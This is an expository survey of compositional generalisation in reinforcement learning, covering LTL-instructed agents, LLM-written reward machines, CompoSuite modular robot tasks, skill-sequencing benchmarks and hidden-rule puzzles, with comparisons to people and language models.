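The algebra can describe only where an episode should end. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can also describe what should happen on the way. Its basic units are propositions, statements such as "the agent is on a red square" that are true or false at each step. A program called a labelling function determines which ones are true. Besides "and", "or" and "not", LTL has the temporal operators "next", "until", "eventually" and "always".

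The opening example can be written as "not C until A, and from then on not C until B", which ends as soon as the agent reaches B. If it were written as "eventually A and after that eventually B, and always not C", an agent could break the instruction but never finish it, because it could still touch C later.

LTL2Action gives the agent a reward of 1 for completing a formula and −1 for breaking it. After every step, a procedure called progression rewrites the formula to contain only what remains to be done, so the agent doesn't need to remember what it has done. For example, once the agent has reached A, the instruction above becomes "not C until B". A neural network encodes the remaining formula, and PPO trains the policy.

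Earlier methods often passed the agent only the next subtask. Vaezipoor and colleagues show how this can fail, using an example with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Both rooms contain a blue square, but one also has a red square and the other a green one. If the task is to go to blue and then green, an agent that sees only "go to blue" picks the wrong room half the time.

The main experiments use LetterWorld, a 7-by-7 grid in which each of 12 letters appears twice. In one group of tasks, the agent must collect letters in order while avoiding others. Training formulas had up to three levels of nesting and two sequences to complete in parallel, while test formulas had up to six levels or three sequences. The table shows the average total reward, which isn't a success rate because a timeout counts as 0.

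| What the agent receives | As in training | Deeper formulas | More sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining formula, graph network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Remaining formula, recurrent network | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Original formula, recurrent network | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |
| Which letters help or harm now | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The graph network processes the formula's tree of operators from the bottom up, while the recurrent network processes the formula as a string of symbols. Both handle familiar formulas, but only the graph network scores as well on deeper ones. Adding a third parallel sequence lowered every agent's score. Pretraining the graph network in a world without a map, where the agent chooses which proposition to make true, sped up learning but raised its score on formulas with three parallel sequences only from 0.57 to 0.64.

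### Longer formulas and new conjunctions

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) leaves less of the work to the network. The program first converts the formula into a Büchi automaton, a chart of the task's stages with arrows for the events that lead from one to another. It then finds the paths through the chart that satisfy the formula and turns each path into a series of steps, each with something to reach and something to avoid. The agent's value function estimates which series is most likely to succeed quickly from the current position, and the policy carries it out. Büchi automata can also represent endless tasks, such as visiting blue and green in turn forever, for which LTL2Action has no useful reward.

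The policy trains on random series of steps and never receives a formula. In LetterWorld, the training series had at most three steps. The table gives success rates on longer series and includes GCRL-LTL as an example of a method that plans a path but pursues one proposition at a time.

| Method | 12 letters in order | 6 letters in order, with others to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 89% | 13% |
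| GCRL-LTL | 93% | 62% |
| DeepLTL | 98% | 95% |

LTL2Action's 13 per cent is hard to reconcile with the reward of 0.98 that its own paper reports on deeper formulas. Differences in training or in how the researchers sampled the formulas may explain the gap, so the size of DeepLTL's lead over LTL2Action is uncertain.

A formula's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. DeepLTL succeeded 98 per cent of the time on a formula with 11 different letters and an automaton of 656 states. It succeeded 82 per cent of the time on the much shorter "avoid a, b, c, d and e until you reach f, then reach g". This second task has a simple automaton but forbids ten of the 49 squares. Performance also generally fell when Jackermeier and Abate increased the number of propositions from 8 to 20 in another environment, because some training runs never learned to reach every region.

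*One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) argues that the main difficulty is how propositions combine in the environment, and that the structure of the formula matters little. Its method, GenZ-LTL, went back to pursuing one subgoal at a time and still did better than earlier methods on complex, unseen formulas.

In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for and against this view. They built a simulated warehouse where many propositions can be true together, for instance when the agent is in region A carrying both a crate and a vase. DeepLTL represents each step as a list of every acceptable combination of true propositions. With four propositions, "a and not c" becomes four entries: a alone, a with b, a with d, and a with both b and d. The new method, StructLTL, finds the shortest equivalent formula and encodes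 it in layers, first the propositions, then the groups joined by "and", then the alternatives joined by "or".

All the agents in this test trained on conjunctions of at most two propositions and then attempted six tasks with unseen conjunctions of three. StructLTL succeeded in 77 to 97 per cent of episodes, depending on the task. DeepLTL succeeded in 70 to 78 per cent on three of the tasks but 4 to 12 per cent on the other three. A version of GenZ-LTL succeeded in 45 to 77 per cent. The way the network represents a combination therefore made a large difference, even though every proposition was familiar.

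In another environment, all green zones vanish when the agent first enters a purple one, so an early choice can make a later step impossible. GenZ-LTL pursues one subgoal at a time, while StructLTL takes later steps into account. On five tasks where looking ahead mattered less, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 92 to 100 per cent of episodes, about the same as StructLTL. On three tasks that required looking ahead, GenZ-LTL's success rate dropped to between 49 and 65 per cent, while StructLTL's stayed above 90.

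These methods also have to build the automaton, which in the worst case grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) build it as the agent acts and use the information in each automaton state to describe the task to the policy. They report success on complex formulas that existing methods fail on.

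### Matching the network to the grid

The part of the network that processes the image can also determine whether an agent follows new instructions. In *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented at a 2022 workshop, León, Shanahan and Belardinelli revisited the finding that agents needed about 100 practice words before they could apply "not" to new ones. They trained agents with as few as six objects on instructions that used "not" and "or", such as "get something different from mud".

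León and colleagues compared the size of a network's convolutional filters, and of the steps they take across the image, with the size of a grid tile. A filter 8 pixels wide that moves 4 pixels at a time fits tiles of 8 pixels but not tiles of 9, where it keeps straddling the border between neighbouring tiles. They call a network weakly aligned if its filter and step sizes divide the tile size exactly, and strongly aligned if its final output also has one position for each tile.

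All the networks did similarly well on the training instructions. Only strongly aligned networks carried out new instructions correctly when these appeared as pictures within the image, but weakly aligned networks also succeeded when the instructions came through a separate channel. Alignment probably helps because an aligned network produces much the same features for an object wherever it is, which makes a rule learned with one object easier to apply to others.

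León and colleagues used test maps with two kinds of unseen instruction to distinguish instruction-following from good navigation. "Reliable" instructions pointed to objects that earned a reward, and "deceptive" ones to objects that carried a penalty. An agent that ignores its instructions would score the same with both, so the researchers looked for a score about twice as high with the reliable ones.

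*Agent, do you see it now?* likewise suggests that a convolutional design suited to the environment may matter more than training a generic one in that environment. Both findings are easier to apply to grid worlds, where the designer knows the tile size, than to camera images, which have no tiles to align with.

### Letting a language model write the task

Someone still has to write the formula or automaton. A reward machine is an automaton in which each state stands for a subtask. An event such as picking up a key moves the machine to the next state and can give the agent a reward. Until recently, experts usually designed these machines by hand for each task.

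In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the automaton from an English description of the task and an image of the environment. It also writes the Python code that detects events and a short instruction for each state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model criticises the draft over several rounds, and a person can correct it. During training, the policy receives the environment's observation and a vector representing the current instruction. Instructions about red and blue keys have similar vectors, so experience with a red key can help with a blue one.

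On three long grid tasks with locked doors and keys, a DQN agent with such a machine earned nearly the maximum reward, while the comparison agents, including an ordinary DQN agent, made no progress. This mainly shows the value of intermediate rewards, since ordinary DQN was rewarded only at the end. A separate test in XLand-MiniGrid, a grid world with a large collection of tasks, is more relevant to generalisation. A single agent trained on up to ten tasks at once kept a high success rate only if it had both the machine's rewards and the instruction vectors. With the rewards alone, it had no information about which subtask to do.

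Creus Castanver and colleagues then trained an agent on two tasks and gave it a third task made up of similar subtasks, along with a new machine written by the language model. The agent solved the third task without further training, but a single demonstration doesn't establish how often such transfer works. The approach also depends on the quality of the machine. Larger language models wrote correct machines more reliably, and a faulty event detector could reward the agent for the wrong thing.

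### Does the logic do the agent's work?

One possible objection is that these methods give the agent a breakdown of the task that it should have learned to produce itself. DeepLTL's policy only learns to reach some things while avoiding others, and an exact algorithm works out the rest, so its success with a 656-state automaton is largely due to the algorithm. In ARM-FM, the language model divides the task into subtasks for the agent.

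The defence of this division is that it makes failures easier to diagnose. If an agent ignores "find not a box", it may have misunderstood "not" or may simply be bad at finding things. In LetterWorld, a recurrent network's reward rose from 0.32 to 0.89 when it received a formula for what remained to be done instead of the original formula. The grid and the movements were the same, so much of the earlier failure must have come from difficulty keeping track of the instruction. DeepLTL's failures on the short formula with five forbidden letters had a different cause. Its program worked out the steps correctly, but the agent had trouble carrying them out.

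This defence justifies the experiments as tests of particular abilities, but it doesn't show that an agent could discover useful parts for itself or recognise them without help. Vaezipoor and colleagues assume an error-free labelling function, which is easy to provide in a simulator. A robot that had to judge from a camera whether it had reached A could misjudge and stop in the wrong place, even if it followed the formula perfectly.

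## Robot tasks assembled from interchangeable parts: CompoSuite

The methods in the previous section divide an instruction into steps. A designer can also divide the policy network into parts, with one part for a particular robot arm and another for a particular object. If each part works with any of the others, the agent can attempt a new combination of arm and object by joining parts it already has. *CompoSuite* (Mendez, Hussing and colleagues, 2022) provides a large set of simulated robot tasks for testing this idea.

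### 256 tasks from 16 elements

Each task takes one element from each column.

| Robot arm | Object | Obstacle | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIWA | box | none | pick up and place in a bin |
| Jaco | hollow box | wall in front of the object | push into a bin |
| Panda | dumbbell | doorway in front of the object | drop into a trash can |
| Gen3 | plate | wall in front of the goal | place on a shelf |

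This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 tasks. Different elements require different behaviour. For example, the gripper can pick up the box from above but has to hold the hollow box by an edge and the dumbbell by its bar. The wall and the doorway block opposite parts of the space.

Like the object-centric Atari agents, the agent receives positions instead of images. It also receives a task descriptor, a list of 16 zeros and ones that identifies the four elements. It needs the descriptor because the positions don't show the object's shape or whether the obstacle is a wall or a doorway. At each step the agent outputs target angles for the arm's seven joints and a command to open or close the gripper. The reward rises in stages as the arm reaches the object, grasps it and moves it, and equals its maximum of 1 only when the task succeeds.

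Mendez and colleagues tested whether the tasks differ by giving trained agents descriptors with one wrong element. Performance dropped sharply when the arm, object or objective was wrong, but much less when the obstacle was wrong, so the 256 tasks are probably not all equally distinct.

### How the modular agent chooses an action

Mendez and colleagues compared three kinds of agent, all trained with PPO for 10 million steps per task:

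- The single-task agents each have a small network of their own and learn one task. They can't attempt unseen tasks.
- The shared agent has one larger network for all tasks. The descriptor is part of its input, and it has to learn how to use it.
- The modular agent has 16 small networks, one for each element. Together they have about as many weights as the shared network.

Suppose the training set leaves out the task in which the Jaco arm reaches through a doorway, picks up a plate and puts it on a shelf. The modular agent has met all four elements in other tasks. At each step of the new task, its network works as follows:

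1. The descriptor selects the doorway, plate, shelf and Jaco modules. The other 12 modules do nothing.
2. The doorway module passes the obstacle's position through a layer of 32 units.
3. The plate module processes the object's position in its first layer. Its second layer combines the result with the doorway module's output.
4. The shelf module processes the goal's position and combines it with the plate module's output, using layers of 64 units.
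5. The Jaco module processes the arm's joint positions and velocities, brings in the shelf module's output at the third of its four layers, and outputs the action.

To do the same task with the IIWA arm, the agent would keep the first three modules and replace the last. A plate module can't do anything alone, unlike the value functions in the Boolean task algebra, each of which could solve a whole task. The replacement works only if every arm module can use the same signal from the shelf module. The reward doesn't require this directly, so the modules have to acquire a common format by training with many different partners. Each episode changes only the four modules that took part.

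### Success on unseen tasks

The single-task agents succeeded in about 40 per cent of episodes. With 56 training tasks, the shared and modular agents did only slightly better on those tasks. With 224, the modular agent succeeded on its training tasks about twice as often as the single-task agents, while the shared agent did no better than with 56. The next table gives success rates on held-out tasks, including splits where all tasks share one element and splits where one element appears in only one training task.

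| Training tasks | Shared | Modular |
|---|---|---|
| 224 of all 256 | 41% | 88% |
| 56 of all 256 | 18% | 8% |
| 32 of the 64 IIWA tasks | 49% | 12% |
| 32 of the 64 pick-and-place tasks | 22% | 40% |
| 32 of the 64 hollow-box tasks | 13% | 12% |
| 32 of the 64 tasks without an obstacle | 18% | 9% |
| 56, only one with pick-and-place | 9% | 1% |
| 56, only one with the hollow box | 9% | 1% |
| 56, only one with the wall in front of the object | 3% | 1% |
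| 56, only one with the IIWA arm | 0% | 0% |

The modular agent's 88 per cent shows that a network trained from scratch can recombine parts of a robot task. But that test is fairly easy, because every task has 12 neighbours that differ from it in one element, and an agent trained on 224 tasks has practised 10 or 11 of them on average, compared with two or three for an agent trained on 56.

An agent might therefore succeed on a held-out task by reusing its behaviour from a neighbouring task. For each held-out task, Mendez and colleagues found the neighbour whose policy worked best on it, then checked whether that policy's success predicted the agent's own. It explained 19 per cent of the variation in the shared agent's success and 3 per cent in the modular agent's, so simple reuse probably doesn't explain how the agents succeeded. The evidence is weaker for the modular agent because it succeeded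 on most tasks, which left little variation to predict.

The two agents had different weaknesses. After training on 224 tasks, the shared agent did about as well on new tasks as on familiar ones, but it hadn't learned the training tasks well. The modular agent learned the 32 IIWA training tasks well but generalised poorly, failing on most of the others.

Mendez and colleagues attribute this failure to how little training each module gets. With 224 tasks, the average module is used in 56. With 32 IIWA tasks, the arm module is used in all 32, but each of the others in only about eight. The number of tasks can't be the whole explanation, though, because the pick-and-place split has the same numbers and the modular agent succeeded there 40 per cent of the time.

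When only one training task includes pick-and-place, the pick-and-place module always trains with the same three other modules, so it isn't trained to produce a signal that other arms can use. The shared agent did slightly better, but almost entirely with the arm from that one task, succeeding in 30 per cent of the held-out tasks with that arm and 3 per cent of those with other arms.

### The decomposition comes from the designer

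The modular agent's designer divides the observation into four parts (arm, object, obstacle and objective), puts the modules in order and provides a descriptor that selects the right ones. The agent therefore doesn't have to discover that a task consists of these parts. Dividing the observation also prevents some shortcuts. For instance, the plate module receives no information about the arm's joints, so it can't learn a grasp that depends on them.

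The same design limits the agent to tasks that fit it. A fifth arm would need a new module and new training. A camera image isn't already divided into object and obstacle, and many tasks have no agreed list of parts. The comparison with the shared agent is also uneven, because that agent received the descriptor but not the division of the observation. Mendez and colleagues recommend that researchers state whether an agent had this information.

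In the later paper *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues (2023) asked whether better data would reduce the need for modules. They recorded a million steps of each CompoSuite task at several levels of skill, then trained new agents on the recordings alone. Some used behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. Others used implicit Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning method that also uses the recorded rewards to judge which actions were good.

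| Method and network | Expert data, training tasks | Expert data, held-out tasks | Mixed data, held-out tasks | One IIWA task, held-out IIWA tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, ordinary | 87% | 73% | 7% | 2% |
| Cloning, modular | 97% | 88% | 17% | 11% |
| Q-learning, ordinary | 65% | 68% | 7% | 3% |
| Q-learning, modular | 90% | 86% | 18% | 18% |

An ordinary network trained to imitate expert recordings of 224 tasks succeeded in 73 per cent of held-out tasks. The shared agent trained with PPO had succeeded in 41 per cent, so much of its difficulty was probably in learning by trial and error. The modular networks still did better than the ordinary one, but the expert recordings came from a modular agent, whose behaviour may be easier for another modular network to copy.

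In the mixed data, only 76 training tasks had expert recordings. The other 148 had recordings from early in training, when about 1 per cent of attempts succeeded. The expert tasks covered all 16 elements equally, so an agent that had separated the elements could have applied what it learned from the expert recordings to the other tasks, but none did this well. When training included only one IIWA task, the modular networks succeeded in at least 95 per cent of their training tasks but no more than 18 per cent of the new IIWA tasks.

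### Learning how the parts connect

Pham, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, let the network learn part of the structure. Their transformer still receives the robot, object, obstacle and goal as separate inputs, and each element has its own small network to process it. But the transformer learns how much each part should draw on the others, instead of following an order of information flow set by the designer.

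The hand-built network puts the arm module last, where it can't influence the other modules. When the connections were learned instead, every module relied most heavily on the arm module. Pham and colleagues trained both designs on recordings of 14 of the 64 IIWA tasks, and the network with learned connections had nearly twice the hand-built network's success rate on held-out tasks.

They then used the same idea to create training data. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic examples in small steps, generated recordings for the 50 tasks that had none. An offline method trained a policy on each set of generated recordings and tested it in the simulator. If the policy succeeded often enough, its recordings joined the training data for the next round. After four rounds, the average success rate on 32 held-out tasks was 55 per cent, 22 percentage points higher than after the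 first round.

This result is impressive with only 14 real tasks, but it isn't strictly zero-shot generalisation. The procedure used trial runs on the held-out tasks to decide which data to keep, and the 55 per cent figure is based on the best policy found for each task. The average without that selection also rose from round to round, so the improvement doesn't come only from picking lucky results. A transformer that cut the input into arbitrary pieces did worst of all the designs at the start, so some knowledge of the parts was still necessary.

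### A separate network for every task

Dividing a network also reduces how much experience its parts share. In *Contextual Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Reef Monitoring*, Laux, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case with agents that search for marine organisms. They compared one network that receives the task as an extra input with a "mixture of experts", which here means a separate network for each training task. (The term more often refers to a single network that chooses among internal sub-networks.)

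In a simple grid world, agents had to collect organisms of one colour and avoid the rest. They trained on four colours and were tested on two others. The experts learned the training colours faster, and also ended with slightly better scores when the organisms' positions varied. On the new colours, they did much worse than the single network because they kept using a strategy for an old colour and ran into the wrong organisms. The single network hadn't learned to collect the new colours either. With fixed positions, training did not change its score on them, so its advantage came mainly from avoiding disastrous mistakes.

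In a more realistic underwater simulator, the agents trained on 20 combinations of water current and organism, then attempted 17 new tasks, most of them with diagonal currents. The two approaches did about equally well, probably because the new tasks were so similar to the old ones. The single network needed a twentieth of the memory that the other approach needed.

The grid result is evidence that using separate experts can hurt generalisation, but not that CompoSuite's kind of module does, because the experts had no common parts to recombine and the new colours were primitives the agent had not seen. The modular agent's poor results with 56 tasks are more direct evidence that dividing a network can make generalisation worse.

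### Known skills in a new order

In CompoSuite, all four modules contribute to every action. A robot can also combine skills by performing them one after another. *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with RoboCombine, a benchmark of 19 ordered pairs of familiar skills, such as "place the fan on the pad, then turn the switch". It runs each pair 20 times in simulation.

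The four policies in the main comparison are large pretrained models that learned their skills by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. None was given demonstrations of the pairs.

Zhang and colleagues ran each policy in three ways. The policy received the whole instruction at once, one skill at a time with a learned program deciding when to switch, or one skill at a time with the simulator providing the correct time to switch.

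| Policy | Single skills, average | Whole instruction | Learned switch | Correct switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motus | 88.7% | 10.0% | 17.4% | 19.7% |
| FastWAM | 91.9% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| LingBot-VLA | 86.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| π0.5 | 82.7% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Motus succeeds 91 per cent of the time at placing a fan and 84 per cent at turning a switch. If success at each were independent, it would complete both about 76 per cent of the time. It failed in all 20 attempts, even with the correct switch. The policy received only one skill at a time, so misunderstanding the order can't explain the failures.

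Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the handoff between skills. In training, each skill starts with the arm in a standard position and the objects in a normal arrangement, but in a pair, the second skill starts wherever the first one ended, perhaps with the arm low over the table. They tried three remedies on a version of π0.5, always with the correct switch. One trained the skills from randomly altered starting states. Another returned the arm to its standard position between skills but left the objects where they were. The third, Pose Robust Task Initialization (PRTI), trained each skill from states near the end of successful demonstrations of other skills.

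| Remedy | First skill completed | Second completed, if the first was | Both in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| Random starting states | 34% | 12.5% | 4.2% |
| Arm reset | 32% | 29.8% | 9.5% |
| PRTI | 46% | 39.9% | 18.2% |

Resetting the arm made the second skill about four times as likely to succeed, which is good evidence that the handoff matters. PRTI did even better without resetting the arm or using demonstrations of pairs. Random starting states helped less, perhaps because many are unlike the states a previous skill would leave.

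But the first column, which follows from the other two, shows that the policy also failed at the first skill, before any handoff, in about two-thirds of attempts. Better handoffs alone would therefore leave most attempts unsuccessful. The extra objects in the scene may have caused the failures at the first skill.

Demonstrating whole pairs doesn't easily solve the problem either. A model trained on some complete sequences succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at those sequences, 15 per cent of attempts at sequences that partly overlapped with them, and 4.4 per cent of attempts at sequences with no overlap.

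The researchers tested 13 sequences of two to five skills on a physical two-armed robot, with partial credit for each stage. On sequences with no overlap, a model trained on complete sequences averaged 0.05 out of 1, while one given a single skill at a time averaged 0.77. When the switches were correct, PRTI raised the average over all 13 sequences from 0.75 to 0.80, but this gain is small and each sequence was attempted only five times.

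Reinforcement learning might help with handoffs, since an agent that learns by trial and error also practises from the awkward positions its mistakes produce. In the OpenVLA study described earlier, PPO did much better than imitation learning when objects started in new places. RoboCombine's experiments don't test whether PPO keeps that advantage when a robot moves from one skill to the next.

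## Small puzzles with hidden rules: people and agents compared

CompoSuite gives the agent a descriptor of the parts that make up each task. The puzzles in this section come without a descriptor, so the player has to work out the rules by acting. Success on held-out puzzles doesn't prove that an agent has learned the rules. Rules also produce statistical patterns, such as red tiles tending to have red neighbours, and an agent can score fairly well by learning only those patterns.

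### Boards with and without a grammar

Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, designed an experiment to tell the two apart. The player sees a 7-by-7 board with one red tile showing. The other tiles are covered, and each is either red or blue. The task ends when the player has found every red tile, and a good player uncovers few blue ones.

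A small grammar, a set of rules applied repeatedly, generates the patterns of red tiles. A pattern starts from the visible red tile and grows as a chain, a tree or a loop. A chain extends in a straight line, a tree branches at right angles, and a loop consists of joined 2-by-2 squares. After each step, growth stops with probability 0.5. A player who recognises a chain can follow the line and ignore the tiles beside it.

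The control boards have similar statistics but no grammar. Kumar and colleagues made them as follows:

1. They trained a neural network on the grammar's boards to predict the colour of one hidden tile from all the others. It was right about 99 per cent of the time.
2. They filled a new board with red and blue at random.
3. They hid one tile, took the network's probability that it was red, and recoloured it with that probability.
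4. They did the same for every other tile in random order, and repeated the whole pass 20 times.

The two sets of boards did not differ significantly in the balance of red and blue, or in how often neighbouring tiles or runs of three matched.

The agent was an RL²-type recurrent network. Kumar and colleagues trained one version on a million grammar boards and another on a million control boards, then tested each on held-out boards of its own kind. For each kind, they also recruited 25 people, who played 24 boards without any training.

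People did better on the grammar boards than on the control boards, uncovering fewer blue tiles, while the agent did better on the control boards. People also outperformed the agent on both kinds of board. When the researchers gave the agent a convolutional layer, which suits patterns made of neighbouring tiles, it outperformed people on the control boards but still did worse than them on the grammar boards, so general weakness probably doesn't explain its results there.

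The control boards may be unusually easy for a neural network to learn because another neural network produced them. They were also matched to the grammar boards on only three statistics, which leaves many others unmatched. How play changed within a board is better evidence. On grammar boards, people found red tiles at a higher rate in the second half, as expected if they first identified the shape and then followed it. The agent's rate rose only on control boards. Some control boards also happened to be ones the grammar could have produced. People did better on those than on the other control boards, while the agent did about equally well on both.

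Kumar and colleagues claim only that this common type of agent learned the statistics instead of the rules, not that networks can't learn such rules. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (2022) uses matched controls for several sets of rules and reports preliminary evidence of the same contrast between people and many neural agents.

### Predicting a description of the board

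Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) tried to move the agent towards the human pattern in a follow-up, *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*. This time they used 4 by 4 boards built from people's choices. Each participant saw a board with one tile covered and picked the colour that would make the board follow a very simple rule. The next participant saw the resulting board with a different tile covered. The researchers kept the 500 most frequent boards and, as before, used a network to make matched controls.

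A PPO agent trained only on the people's boards still did better on the control boards, although it had never practised on them. Kumar and colleagues then gave the agent a side task. While it played, its network also had to predict a vector that represented a description of the complete board. Training minimised

loss = L_PPO + c × L_description

where L_PPO is the usual PPO loss, L_description is the mean squared error of the predicted vector, and c sets the weight of the side task. The agent never received the description as input. The table shows how the choice of description affected its results on held-out boards.

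| Description to predict | Boards on which the agent did better |
|---|---|
| None | control |
| The colours of all the tiles | no significant difference |
| Computer-written text listing each red tile's row and column | control |
| Text written by people | people's boards |
| Program made of basic drawing commands | no significant difference |
| Program that can also use learned commands | people's boards |

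The programs move a pen around the board. In the last version, the program-writing system, DreamCoder, could save a useful sequence of commands as a new command, such as one that draws a U shape. People describing the boards likewise wrote "U shape" instead of listing tiles. Boards that people described briefly tended to have short programs in this version, but not in the version limited to basic commands.

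Kumar and colleagues conclude that the difference came from abstract concepts in the descriptions. The text results alone would support this less strongly, because the language model that turned text into vectors may represent "U shape" better than it represents a list of coordinates. But the programs, which didn't go through that model, produced the same pattern.

The agent trained with people's descriptions became more like a human player. It did best of all the agents on people's boards, but worse than the agent with no side task on the control boards. Collecting descriptions also gets expensive in larger environments, because people would have to describe many more situations.

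### Alchemy: using what an experiment reveals

Every click on a tile gives information about the pattern, so players don't need to experiment deliberately. Wang, King and colleagues (2021) used *Alchemy* to test whether agents could experiment and then use the results. In each round, the player has three stones and 12 potions. Dipping a stone in a potion may change the stone's size, shape or colour, and therefore its value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. The player scores by dropping stones into a cauldron.

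The effects of the potions and the values of the stones depend on a hidden "chemistry", which stays fixed for a game of ten rounds and then changes. (Wang and colleagues call a round a trial and a game an episode.) The 167,424 possible chemistries share some principles. For example, red and green potions always have opposite effects. If red makes small stones large in one game, a player who knows this principle can infer that green makes large stones small.

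The researchers built a 3D video game and a symbolic version, in which the agent receives a list of the objects' features and only has to choose a stone and where to put it. The table gives average scores per game.

| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| IMPALA agent, 3D | 140.2 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| V-MPO agent, symbolic | 155.4 |
| V-MPO agent, 3D | 156.2 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |

The random heuristic dips a stone in random potions until it is worth 15 points, then moves on to the next stone. The ideal observer is a program that tracks every chemistry consistent with the results so far and searches for the best actions in the current round. V-MPO, a strong algorithm of the time, trained on a billion symbolic games, yet its score was only 7 per cent of the way from the heuristic's to the ideal observer's. Seeing and moving in 3D can't have been the main difficulty, since the symbolic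 version was no easier for V-MPO.

The potions the V-MPO agent tried usually revealed enough to narrow down the chemistry, but it didn't use this information. It used as many potions in the last round as in the first, while the ideal observer used fewer in the last. A model that ignored the pairing of potions with opposite effects also predicted the agent's choices better than one that took it into account.

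Wang and colleagues then looked for additions that would help:

- When the symbolic agent received the true chemistry as an extra input, it scored close to the ideal observer.
- When it received the list of chemistries that were still possible, it did almost as well. It also used fewer potions in later rounds and took advantage of the opposite pairs.
- When it had to predict the chemistry and count the visible stones and potions of each type as side tasks during training, it approached the ideal observer without any extra input in the test.

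In the tile game, side tasks also changed what the agent learned, and the useful ones described the hidden board. In Alchemy, however, the side task of counting visible objects helped more than that of predicting the chemistry. The agent could already see those objects, so it probably had trouble forming a usable internal representation of them. In the 3D version, knowing the chemistry helped much less unless the agent also had the side tasks or the symbolic list of objects.

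Language models later did better on a text version without any training on the game. Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, a paper later revised to include models from 2025, tested four of them on ten games per condition. With no hints, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini beat the random heuristic, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4o didn't do so reliably. None improved significantly over the ten rounds, in Gemini's case because it was already doing well in the first. (Alchemy's principles had been public since 2021, so the models may have read about them.)

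When Sawyer and colleagues asked the models to summarise their observations after each round, all but o4-mini improved significantly during a game. In another test, the chemistry changed halfway through without warning. Gemini and Claude recovered fully if they wrote summaries and knew some of the principles in advance, but their scores collapsed without this help.

### Changing one feature of a rule

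In the Game of Hidden Rules, the player clears a 6-by-6 board by moving pieces into four buckets at the corners. A hidden rule determines which moves are allowed, and a refused piece returns to its place. Pulick, Menkov and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules*, compared four rules that are equally hard for a player who guesses, since a random move is right a quarter of the time:

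- Quadrant: each piece goes into the nearest bucket.
- Alternating: the bottom-left bucket and the top-right bucket take turns.
- Clockwise: each piece goes into the next bucket clockwise.
- Shape: each of the four shapes has its own bucket.

About 25 people played each rule. Two algorithms, DQN and the older REINFORCE, learned each rule from scratch 50 times. For both algorithms, difficulty increased in the order the rules are listed, with shape much the hardest. People found the rules about equally hard, and the only significant difference was between the quadrant and alternating rules.

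The algorithms' trouble with shapes probably came from their input, which had a separate entry for every shape in every square, so a star in one square had nothing in common with a star in another. Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this explanation in *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*. They trained transformer agents on either a grid of this kind or a list of objects, each with its colour, shape and position. Rules about position were easiest with the grid, while rules that assigned colours or shapes to buckets were among the easiest with the list. Rules about the order in which to remove colours or shapes were hard with both.

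Pulick and colleagues also loosened each rule. In one variation of the clockwise rule, every second piece could go into any bucket. Both algorithms learned every loosened rule more easily than the original. People found the loosened shape and quadrant rules about as hard as the originals, but found the loosened clockwise and alternating rules significantly harder. This is surprising because people passed the test by making ten correct moves in a row, which is easier to do by luck when more moves are allowed.

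A possible reason is that people test hypotheses, and a refused move rules some of them out, while free moves fit almost any hypothesis. An algorithm that just raises the probability of successful moves benefits when more moves succeed. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

Agents also couldn't always apply a rule they had learned to new arrangements of pieces. Mathew and colleagues trained the grid agent with pieces on only half of the squares, arranged like one colour of a checkerboard. Its error rate was typically 25 to 35 per cent on those squares, but 55 to 75 per cent for most rules when pieces could be anywhere. On the quadrant rule it was over 80 per cent, which is worse than guessing. They tested the agent with the object list on 16 pieces instead of nine. Its errors rose modestly for rules about colour or shape, and often much more for rules about order.

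Practising the parts of a compound rule could make the whole easier to learn. For a rule that combined the quadrant rule with removing pieces in reading order, the object-list agent needed about a fifth of the usual number of moves after practising both parts, while the grid agent gained little. Mathew and colleagues conclude that object lists make it easier to reuse what an agent has learned. The results for another rule, which combined colours with a clockwise order, fit that conclusion less well. The grid agent learned it in 13 per cent of the usual moves after practising only the colours, a larger saving than the object-list agent made after practising both parts. Practising unrelated rules could slow learning, and in several cases the object-list agent then took more than three times as long as an agent with no practice.

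### Language models and new rules in 2026

Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *Witness*. The player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal. Hidden rules determine which paths are valid, and after a wrong attempt the game highlights the squares that broke a rule. The private test has 17 games with 20 levels each, all with rules the researchers generated for it.

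The best of 18 models, Claude Fable 5, solved 24 per cent of the levels when it couldn't run code, or nearly five levels per game on average. This figure understates its ability on individual levels, because one failure ended the game and all later levels counted as unsolved. GPT-6 Astra solved slightly fewer levels in total but finished all 20 in 10 of its 85 games, while Fable 5 did so in two.

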